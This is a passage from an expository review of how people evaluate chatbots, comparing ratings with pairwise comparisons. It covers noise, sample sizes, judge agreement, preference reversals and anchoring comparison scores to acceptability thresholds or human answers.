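Direct comparison produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, so asking for a comparison is usually better than subtracting scores. The gains were largest for circles and piano notes, which resemble the tones in the psychology experiments. Comparison was no more accurate for taglines, which are the closest of the seven to chatbots' replies because workers judged them for originality, clarity and relevance. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so "errors" in those rows means disagreement between workers.

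Comparison was faster in every task, but the times cover the whole task. The comparison version presented the questions in pairs, so workers may have saved time partly by giving fewer answers.

Shah and colleagues also asked which protocol gives better estimates once a researcher combines many judgements. Suppose there are *d* items and *n* judgements, spread evenly. With ratings, each item gets *n*/*d* scores, so the average squared error of the estimates is

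σ_c² × *d*/*n*

where σ_c is the noise in a single score. With comparisons, it is

*C* × σ² × *d*/*n*

where σ is the noise in a single comparison and *C* depends on how far apart the items are relative to that noise. Since *d* and *n* enter both formulas in the same way, collecting more data doesn't change which protocol is better. The choice depends on the noise and on *C*.

The theorem has limited practical use because it gives only a range for *C*, and in the 2014 version that range is never narrower than 0.0002 to 80. With a *C* of 80, comparisons would be better only if their noise were less than about a ninth of the noise in the scores. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both protocols on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. With chatbots, a researcher could use a pair whose order is known, such as a chatbot and a deliberately damaged copy of it.

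They also combined the answers of five workers at a time for three of the tasks. For distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores, 0.168 against 0.330. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgement were about equally noisy, the errors were nearly the same, 0.358 against 0.350. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, and the order matters more than the squared error to someone who only wants to know which chatbot is better.

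Nihar Shah, who worked on these papers, later co-wrote the best-known argument for the other side. Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, prove that ratings can beat rankings even if every judge uses the scale in an arbitrary way, provided that each judge gives better items higher scores. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose A is better than B, one judge would give them 3 and 2, and another would give them 9 and 6. Each judge scores only one chatbot, chosen at random:

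| | Score for A | Score for B | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge gets A | 3 | 6 | B | 3 |
| First judge gets B | 9 | 2 | A | 7 |

Neither judge has seen both chatbots, so their rankings contain no information about which is better. The better chatbot gets the higher score half the time, but the gap between the scores is larger when it does. This holds for any two judges who would both score the better chatbot higher, so a researcher who is more willing to trust large gaps than small ones will pick the better chatbot more than half the time. The advantage may be tiny, and the proof doesn't cover judges who make mistakes more often when scoring than when comparing, as most of the Mechanical Turk workers did.

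### Why agreement is a poor guide

Many studies choose a protocol because judges agree more when using it. The best-controlled recent example is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts rated and compared the same Chinese paintings. On a measure where 1 means that all the experts produced the same ranking, comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalised the numbers.

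Results for conversations are less consistent. In Santhanam and Shaikh's experiment, four groups of 40 workers judged replies from the same three chatbots. Workers who typed a number relative to a human reply agreed most. Their reliability for readability was 0.95 when the human reply always counted as 100, although this figure was not statistically significant, and 0.83 when a program set the human reply's value. Reliability was 0.75 for best-worst choice and 0.59 for a six-point Likert scale. But the Likert figure also rises to 0.75 if we ignore differences in strictness between workers, which rankings don't capture. Best-worst choice also saved little time, averaging 32.5 minutes against 33 for the Likert scale. The numerical scales took about 43 minutes.

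The high agreement on the numerical scales may come from the number 100. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Workers' scores for readability and coherence had a correlation of 0.79 when the human reply counted as 100, compared with 0.1 on the Likert scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest anchoring as a likely reason. If workers adjusted both scores from the same starting number, they would agree with one another without judging either quality carefully.

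Agreement also varies widely between recent studies that use the same protocol. *HEART* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement) among judges who compared emotional-support replies, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 0.52 among judges who compared dementia-care conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people judged which of two assistants a user would find more satisfying, and kappa was only 0.19, or 0.30 with ties excluded.

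Ratings can be even less reliable. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) describes a simulated patient for medical students. People rated its conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, fluency and coherence. Agreement was close to zero on all three, though only 12 conversations were rated, each by two people.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *MEDAL* (2025), people gave yes/no labels for faults in chatbot conversations. They agreed more than 95% of the time about false or unsafe statements, but less often about repetitiveness. Percentages this high are easier to reach when a fault is rare.

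A protocol can be sensitive even when agreement between judges is low, as Lee and colleagues' votes showed. We should expect poor agreement when two chatbots are almost equally good. If two judges each have a 55% chance of voting for the better chatbot, independently of each other, they will agree 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random voting. Yet 780 such votes have an 80% chance of revealing the better chatbot.

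High agreement doesn't make a protocol valid either. If every judge always votes for the longer reply, the judges agree perfectly, but their votes measure only length. This is a problem for Smith and colleagues' test of two chatbots that differed in reply length. They expected the chatbot with longer replies to be better, so they counted the comparisons as more sensitive because judges favoured it. If the extra words were padding, the ratings were more accurate.

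*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* raises a similar question about whose judgement to believe. Two researchers compared about 400 pairs of Alexa Prize conversations, each pair with the same chatbot, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83. In about a third of the pairs, they preferred the conversation that users had rated lower. This happened 45% of the time when the users' ratings were one star apart and 16% when they were four stars apart. The paper treats these contradictions as noise in the ratings, and some surely are, since users have no training and little reason to be careful. But the researchers were guessing from the conversations whether the users would want to come back, whereas the users were reporting on themselves. The researchers may have agreed with each other because they shared an idea of what a good conversation looks like.

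### More than two systems

A set of *d* systems contains *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten chatbots and 4,950 for a hundred. If every pair needed its own 780 comparisons, ten chatbots would require 35,100.

The number of comparisons actually needed is much lower, because comparisons with other chatbots also help to place A and B. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, A is probably better than B. An estimate that goes through C adds up the errors from two sets of votes, so it is worth half as much as a direct comparison. With ten chatbots, A and B can be compared indirectly through each of the other eight. The direct and indirect estimates together are worth 1 + 8 × ½ = 5 times as much as the direct votes alone, so 156 comparisons per pair are enough.

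The number of comparisons also depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. The table shows what it takes to estimate the difference between any two of ten chatbots at least as precisely as 780 direct comparisons would. Its figures hold if the chatbots are close in quality, the statistical model is right and both protocols are equally noisy.

| Design | Pairs compared | Judgements for each | Total |
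|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 45 | 156 | 7,020 |
| Compare nine chatbots with the tenth | 9 | 1,560 | 14,040 |
| Compare each chatbot only with the next in a chain | 9 | 7,020 | 63,180 |
| Rate every chatbot | none | 500 per chatbot | 5,000 |

The chain needs so many votes because an estimate of the difference between its two ends adds up the errors from nine sets of votes. Shah and colleagues prove that chains are a poor design in general. In their experiments on Mechanical Turk, comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and a chain gave the largest.

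A researcher doesn't need to compare every pair. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each group of 50 paintings, and in a test of this design, the resulting order correlated at 0.986 with the order from all the pairs. With a well-connected design, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of systems, as the number of ratings does. A hundred chatbots would need about 77,000 comparisons (16 per pair) or 50,000 ratings.

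Adding an eleventh chatbot a month later requires, in principle, only 500 ratings, or about 1,330 comparisons with the other ten. But because scores varied from day to day, Smith and colleagues had all four of their chatbots rated at the same time. A researcher who follows their example would have to have all eleven chatbots rated again, which would take 5,500 ratings.

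## Do judges who both rate and compare give consistent answers?

The sample-size calculations assumed that ratings and comparisons measure the same thing with different amounts of noise. If so, judges who give A's answer a 5 and B's a 3 should pick A when they see the two together, apart from occasional mistakes. In practice, ratings and comparisons disagree more often than that. Some of this is noise, but some arises because seeing a second answer can change a judge's opinion of the first.

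### What changes when people see two options together

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested whether seeing a second option changes people's judgements even when they don't have to pick a winner. In one experiment, 116 students imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and named the price they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and priced each of them. The rest saw only one. Their average prices were:

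| | Like new, 10,000 entries | Torn cover, 20,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the two groups of students who each saw only one dictionary could be due to chance, since a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in ten. The reversal between the two rows is much too large to be due to chance.

Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore relied on the cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, which mattered more to them than the cover. According to the evaluability hypothesis, features that are hard to judge alone have more influence when people see the options together.

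In another experiment, Hsee separately checked which features were hard to judge. 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers, one with excellent grades who had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and one with mediocre grades who had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the programmer with excellent grades and $26,800 to the more experienced one. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200, respectively. Students also rated, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. Those who saw only one candidate gave average ratings of 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

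If this explanation is right, the reversal should disappear once people know how to judge the difficult feature. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some of them learned that most players had between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

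| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |

Students who knew the range preferred the better sound whether they saw one player or two.

The same knowledge makes ratings more sensitive. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10, based on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave an average rating of 5.13 to an applicant who scored 1,100 and 5.84 to one who scored 1,400. Among students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. So if judges give several chatbots nearly the same rating, the chatbots may be similarly good, or the judges may not know what a good answer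 looks like.

The judge who doesn't cook might give "Ten minutes" a 4 when it is the only answer. With a second answer that says six minutes, the judge would at least learn that one of them is probably wrong, though not which one.

People who rate chatbots usually rate many answers in a row, and Hsee and colleagues count this as partly a joint evaluation. The difference between rating and comparing should therefore be smaller for chatbots than for dictionaries.

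### Ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Thirteen workers from Mechanical Turk rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three of them. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. The two protocols gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs, which are the first two rows of this table:

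| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both protocols favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| The comparison tied, but the ratings had a winner | 17.5% |
| The protocols favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that ratings and comparisons disagreed for about 60% of the pairs. In most of these, one protocol gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two protocols gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs, but this was about a third of the pairs for which both gave a winner, compared with the half expected from tossing a coin.

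Because different workers rated and compared, the study can't show whether one person would contradict themselves. Some of the disagreement must be the ordinary kind between people, and the study allows a rough estimate of how much. Bansal and colleagues also checked one worker's comparisons against the combined comparisons of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table in the same way gives

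40.6 + ½ × (27.5 + 17.5) = 63.1%

Workers who rated therefore agreed with workers who compared about as well as workers who compared agreed with one another. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because three workers' combined judgement is steadier than one worker's. If the protocol made no difference, the 63.1% should have been higher. But ordinary disagreement could still explain much of the inconsistency.

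The inconsistent pairs also tended to have close scores. When one answer was rated higher, the gap between the two scores was larger on average if the same answer also won the comparison. A developer can probably use either protocol to find the better of two answers that differ greatly in quality.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that judges pay attention to different qualities when they rate answers than when they compare them. In one of their examples, the workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the workers who rated them marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which raters reward dense answers and comparers prefer accurate ones. A few workers' explanations are not enough to show which tendency is more common.

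In a further test, judges saw two answers together but scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those from the separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing a second answer can change the scores even if nobody has to pick a winner. The evidence is weak because Bansal and colleagues don't report whether people or a language model gave these scores, or how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

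The choice of protocol also affected a comparison of whole systems. Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B write 64 answers to each of 553 instructions, and a program chose the best one. They trained one version of the program on ratings and another on comparisons, both from a language model. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how far each program raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

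| Program trained on | People compared the answers | People rated the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation protocol favours the system trained with the same protocol, but only one of the two differences supports this. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point difference in the right-hand column is negligible, and the 5.9-point difference in the other column is only just large enough to take seriously. A simpler reading is that one system had an advantage that showed up in the comparisons but not in the ratings. Ratings tie more often, and each tie counts as half a win, which shrinks the differences between systems.

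### Clinicians who rated and compared medical answers

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), the same clinicians both rated and compared language models' answers to medical questions, using an evaluation platform called MOOVE. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 pairwise comparisons of answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means that the answer has notable problems, such as leaving out an important constraint, and −2 means that it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures.

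They conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. Their main evidence is a table of 12 models, which they order by Bradley-Terry score:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
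| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most preferred, yet it also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with a much lower rate, 7.2% against 18.0%. The clinicians barely preferred one to the other, since a lead of 0.09 corresponds to a win rate of 52%, and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, or practically zero. (One of the paper's figures gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table.)

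This is weaker evidence against preferences than it looks, because the models answered different cases. Specialists chose which models to evaluate, and some kinds of case were much harder than others. Suppose a model fails 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 7.6% if a fifth of its cases are hard and 18.8% if three fifths are, though the model is equally safe. The mix of cases affects preference scores less, because both models in a comparison answer the same case. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if clinicians always preferred the safer answer. Elhassan and colleagues warn that the table is not a direct comparison of the models' safety.

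Judgements of the same two answers by the same clinician avoid this problem. Elhassan and colleagues had both kinds of judgement for 5,168 comparisons, with these results:

| The preferred answer's score was | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The clinicians' scores rarely contradicted their preferences. When the two harmlessness scores differed, the clinician had preferred the safer answer 93% of the time (54 of 58). For accuracy, the figure was 97%. These clinicians were far more consistent than Bansal and colleagues' workers, whose ratings and comparisons favoured the same answer in only two thirds of the pairs where neither method produced a tie. But the same clinician scored both answers in a pair, could compare them while scoring, and may have adjusted the scores to fit the choice.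 The result therefore shows that experts can be consistent within one sitting, but not that clinicians who saw only one answer would have given the same scores.

Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on the 46.0% of comparisons in which the preferred answer was no safer than the other, and they treat these preferences as uninformative about safety. However, ties on a five-value scale account for 42.0 of those 46.0 percentage points. If both answers earned a +2, neither was dangerous and the clinician could reasonably choose the clearer one, but if both earned a −2, the clinician was choosing between two dangerous answers. The paper doesn't report how many ties were of each kind. The same ambiguity affects the 19.8% of comparisons in which the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

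So the clinicians' preferences were a good guide to which of two answers they considered safer, at least when the answers' scores differed, but not to whether the preferred answer was safe. The clearest case is ECGs, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, where clinicians failed 89.9% of 1,226 answers on accuracy, harmlessness or both. If they compared 100 pairs of such answers, about 180 of the 200 answers would be failures. The other 20 could appear in at most 20 pairs, so in at least 80 pairs the clinician would be choosing between two failures. Newer models may read ECGs much better than these did, but the same thing will happen wherever most answers are bad.

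GPT-OSS-120B's harmlessness scores averaged +0.82, close to the rubric's +1 for a good answer with minor issues, even though nearly one in five was a failure.

Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the ranking by reversing any vote in which the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. This changes the rank of several models. The correction reverses at most about 6% of votes, judging by the 5,168 comparisons, and it can't help when both answers are equally unsafe. The failure rates are more useful to a hospital than either ranking, although they record clinicians' opinions rather than patient outcomes.

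### Does seeing two answers reveal quality or exaggerate style?

Length is the usual suspected cause when ratings and comparisons disagree, as they did about the chatbot with longer replies in Smith and colleagues' experiment. Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether judges favour longer answers at all. Elhassan and colleagues found that the answers clinicians preferred were longer on average. They also report more failures among long answers than among short ones, but this result is hard to interpret because the harmlessness failure rates in that analysis, 23% for short answers and 50% for long ones, are both higher than any model's rate in their main table. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for length. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and higher-rated answers were no longer than the rest. However, Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens, which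 left little room for padding.

Elhassan and colleagues also argue that "surface" features influenced clinicians slightly more than safety did. They tried to predict each choice from different sets of features, using a measure on which 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means a perfect prediction:

| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness and accuracy | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
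| Refusals and advice to seek further care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The label "surface" is doubtful, because clarity and completeness are clinicians' own ratings. An answer about chest pain that doesn't mention when to call an ambulance is both incomplete and unsafe. The scores fit this overlap. If the safety and surface features had contributed separate information, their combined score would have been about 1.14, which is impossible on this scale. Adding the other features raises the prediction score by 0.18 over the safety features alone and by 0.14 over the surface features alone. Most of what predicts the clinicians' choices is common to both sets, so the analysis can't show that presentation mattered more than safety, or how much of the effect came from length alone.

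Superficial features can also sway judges who see an answer alone. Hsee's students who saw only one dictionary based their judgment on its cover. Hsee (1998) found an even plainer mistake with ice cream. One seller put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it, and another put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. People who saw one serving valued the smaller amount more, while those who saw both valued the larger amount more. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's 1998 experiments in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, with mostly similar results. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a summary of a conference talk about the replication, reports that the preference for the smaller option appeared in all three studies with 403 participants, with effects of 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. The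 evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker.

When judges rate chatbot answers separately, a short answer that seems complete may get a higher rating than a fuller one with an obvious gap, even though the fuller one would help the user more. A judge who saw both would notice what the short answer left out, so in this case comparison corrects a superficial judgement.

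But comparison can also make people care about differences that they would never notice in use. According to *Misprediction of affective outcomes*, Hsee and Zhang found in 2004 that people who see options side by side overestimate how much happier the better one will make them when the options differ only in amount. They called this distinction bias, and it didn't occur when the options differed in kind. Someone who asks a chatbot how to boil an egg normally gets one answer and doesn't know that another chatbot would have written two more sentences. A judge's preference for the longer answer doesn't predict the user's satisfaction if those sentences merely repeat the advice. But if they explain that a large egg needs another minute, the user benefits without ever seeing the shorter answer.

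In experiments with language models as judges, which may not make the same mistakes as people, comparisons recovered real differences that coarse scores had hidden, but also produced winners where there was no difference to find. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote losing answers in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style while keeping the content the same. This reversed about 35% of the model judges' comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and the comparisons in only 2% to 7%. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that model judges often picked a winner when their own scores barely differed, and that on average 13.6% of repeated comparisons went against the majority verdict for the pair. Landesberg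 (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that breaking ties can be useful. GPT-5's separate scores tied for 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while its direct comparisons tied for 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, comparison nearly always produced a winner, and 78.5% of its verdicts were right. The advantage did not hold in stricter tests of choosing the best of four answers on a fixed budget.

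Researchers could test people in the same way, by editing answers themselves so that they know which differences matter. For the egg question, one edited copy of A's answer might leave out the advice to hold the egg under the cold tap, and another might add two sentences on how versatile eggs are. Researchers would randomly assign judges either to rate one version alone or to compare the original with an edited copy. If comparison made judges much better at noticing the missing advice and only slightly more inclined to reward the padding, the extra sensitivity would be worth having. If it mainly increased votes for the padded answer, separate ratings would be the better measure, even if they produced more ties.

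## How can comparisons be tied to an absolute standard?

Comparisons can reveal small differences between chatbots, but the scores they produce can all rise or fall by the same amount without changing any win rate. An anchor prevents this by giving one point on the scale a meaning that doesn't come from the votes. The anchor can be the lowest quality a judge will accept, an answer written by a person, or the output of a system designed to be good or bad.

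### Adding a threshold of acceptability

The simplest anchor takes one extra question: is this answer acceptable? Suppose chatbots A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, and judges accept 27% of B's answers. We can treat the standard of acceptability as one more opponent, with a score *s*₀, that an answer has to beat:

P(*i* is acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*₀)))

Judges accepted 27% of B's answers, so *s*_B − *s*₀ is the natural logarithm of 27/73, or about −1. Since *s*_B is 0, the threshold *s*₀ is 1. A's score equals the threshold, so half of its answers should be acceptable. C's score is two points below the threshold, so 12% of its answers should be acceptable. If judges had accepted 98% of B's answers instead, *s*₀ would be −4, and the predicted acceptance rates for A and C would be 99% and 95%. The comparisons are the same in both cases, but rating a single chatbot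 is enough to distinguish a good group from a poor one.

These estimates are no more precise than the ratings of B. With 100 ratings, B's true figure could plausibly lie between 18% and 36%. A's would then lie between 38% and 60%, and C's between 8% and 17%, even if the comparisons had no error.

The calculation also assumes that preference and acceptability share one scale, which means that the qualities that win votes are the ones that make an answer acceptable. This fails if judges vote for the friendlier answer but accept only answers with the right boiling time. Researchers can test the assumption by having judges rate A and C as well:

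| A acceptable | B acceptable | C acceptable | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | The prediction is right |
| 40% | 27% | 17% | There is one scale, but a point counts for less in acceptability than in votes |
| 20% | 27% | 45% | Votes and acceptability reward different qualities |

In the second row, the formula still works if we multiply *s*ᵢ − *s*₀ by 0.6 and recalculate *s*₀. We need ratings of at least two chatbots to estimate that multiplier, and ratings of a third chatbot to check it.

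Asking judges how much better the winner is doesn't tie scores to an absolute standard. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" with a series of thresholds, but the thresholds apply to the difference between two scores, so they don't fix the overall level.

### How the number of answers moves the threshold

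Arena voters apply a threshold of this sort when they vote that "both are bad". In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), Mechanical Turk workers applied one at every turn of their conversations with four chatbots built on GPT-2, an early language model. Three of the chatbots used the large version (XL), each trained on different conversations, and the fourth used a medium-sized version (M).

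At each turn a worker saw one, two or four candidate replies. Some workers had to pick the best, while others selected every reply they found appropriate, including none. When a worker rejected everything, the chat continued with a randomly chosen reply or with one that the worker wrote. After discarding careless conversations and all opening turns, Liu and colleagues had 10,043 turns. The table shows how often workers selected each chatbot's reply as appropriate, with a range where the two ways of continuing gave different results:

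| Chatbot and training data | Shown alone | Shown in a pair | Shown among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, Blended Skill Talk | 87% | 54–58% | 32–37% |
| XL, Topical Chat | 84% | 46–48% | 25–29% |
| XL, Wizard of Wikipedia | 83% | 48–51% | 29–33% |
| M, Blended Skill Talk | 94% | 45% | 27–30% |

The first chatbot is 1.9 points above the threshold when workers see its replies alone, but 0.5 points below it when they see them among four. This 2.4-point shift is as large as the gap between two chatbots when one wins 92% of the time. If workers had applied a fixed standard, the columns would be about the same.

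Many workers seem to have picked a winner although nobody asked them to. In one set of pairs, they selected the first chatbot's reply in 58% of turns and its rival's in 48%. If they had judged each reply on its own, they would have selected both in about 28% of turns and neither in about 22%. Instead, they selected both in 10% and neither in 5%. Across all the pairs, workers selected exactly one reply in 80% to 90% of turns.

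Users normally see one reply, so the figures for replies shown alone should be the most relevant, but Liu and colleagues distrust them. A worker who clicks "appropriate" every time without reading gives the same ratings as an attentive worker talking to a good chatbot, so the researchers could not filter these conversations as they had the others. Including a deliberately bad chatbot, as Ji and colleagues did, would have exposed the careless workers.

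The same data allow a rough test of the shared scale. When workers had to pick the better of two replies, the first chatbot beat each of the others in 61% or 62% of turns. Starting from its 87% acceptance rate, the formula predicts that workers would accept about 80% of replies from each of the other three. The actual rates were close to this for the two other XL chatbots (84% and 83%), but not for the medium-sized one (94%). The medium-sized chatbot may have produced bland replies that workers accepted but didn't prefer. However, its rate comes from only 13 conversations, so a few careless workers could also explain it.

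Selecting all the appropriate replies also takes more judgements. Liu and colleagues estimated that detecting a ten-point difference between two chatbots would take 196 turns if workers picked the best reply and 667 if they selected every appropriate one. With four chatbots on the screen, the numbers were almost equal, at 430 and 445.

### A human answer as the opponent

If every chatbot competes against the same human answers, its win rate measures how it compares with the people who wrote them, as well as with other chatbots. A chatbot that wins half the time is as good as those people, in the judges' opinion, so the standard depends on how good they are.

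The best-known example is from medicine. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without being told which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They also rated both answers:

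| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Less than acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |

The evaluators rated more than a quarter of the physicians' answers less than acceptable, which the win rate doesn't show. A chatbot could have beaten many of those answers without giving good ones itself. The ratings show that the evaluators thought ChatGPT's answers were good, but these ratings are limited because the evaluators co-authored the study and did not rate accuracy separately.

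The win rate also depended on which human answers ChatGPT was compared with. It fell to 71.4% when Ayers and colleagues kept only physicians' answers longer than the median, and to 62.0% when they kept only the longest quarter, although the chatbot was the same. A win also did not always mean better information. One person asked whether to see a doctor after hitting their head on a metal bar, and the physician listed the symptoms that would warrant a visit. The three evaluators rated the physician's answer higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's answer, which they rated higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

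The evaluators both compared and rated the answers, so we can check the threshold formula here too. ChatGPT's win rate of 78.6% corresponds to a lead of 1.3 points. Physicians' answers were rated acceptable 72.8% of the time, so the formula predicts 91% for ChatGPT, but the evaluators' ratings give 97.4%. If the threshold is "good" instead, the formula predicts 51% and the ratings give 78.5%. Both results imply a lead of about 2.6 points, twice what the preferences imply, probably because each rating is an average over three evaluators, which varies less than a single vote. Doubling the lead fits both thresholds, so the data are compatible with a shared scale, but someone who had rated only the physicians and predicted ChatGPT's ratings from the preferences would have underestimated ChatGPT.

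A later study suggests that replies on this forum are a low standard. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had four doctors rate 50 replies by forum members tagged as physicians. On nine of the ten criteria, including accuracy and safety, at least 45% of the ratings were negative. Cornelisse and colleagues say they included the replies as examples of what people find online, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance. Writing a short reply on Reddit as a volunteer is also different from seeing a patient in a consultation.

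The result can be the opposite with other human answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in real-world advice on medicines. Its evaluators recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers as written by AI, so their opinion of AI may have influenced the scores. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison by Ayers and colleagues with members of the public as raters. It found that people rated an answer as more empathic when they believed a physician had written it, regardless of who had. ChatGPT's answers labelled as a physician's received the highest empathy ratings.

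Human answers can also set a high standard. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a commercial training program in which the user practises negotiating a software contract. Its writers had scripted the other negotiator's lines as an example of good practice. The researchers had a small language model, Llama 3 with further training on 90 such scenarios, write an alternative line for each of 23 turns. Thirty-eight people each saw about half the turns and chose the line that fitted better. In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of those who saw the turn chose the language model's line.

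The script may have had an unfair advantage, because its writers also wrote the user's lines to follow it. At turn 12, the scripted negotiator offers a free consultant for two weeks, and the user's next line begins "I appreciate the suggestion". The language model instead refused any discount, and only 5% of participants preferred its line.

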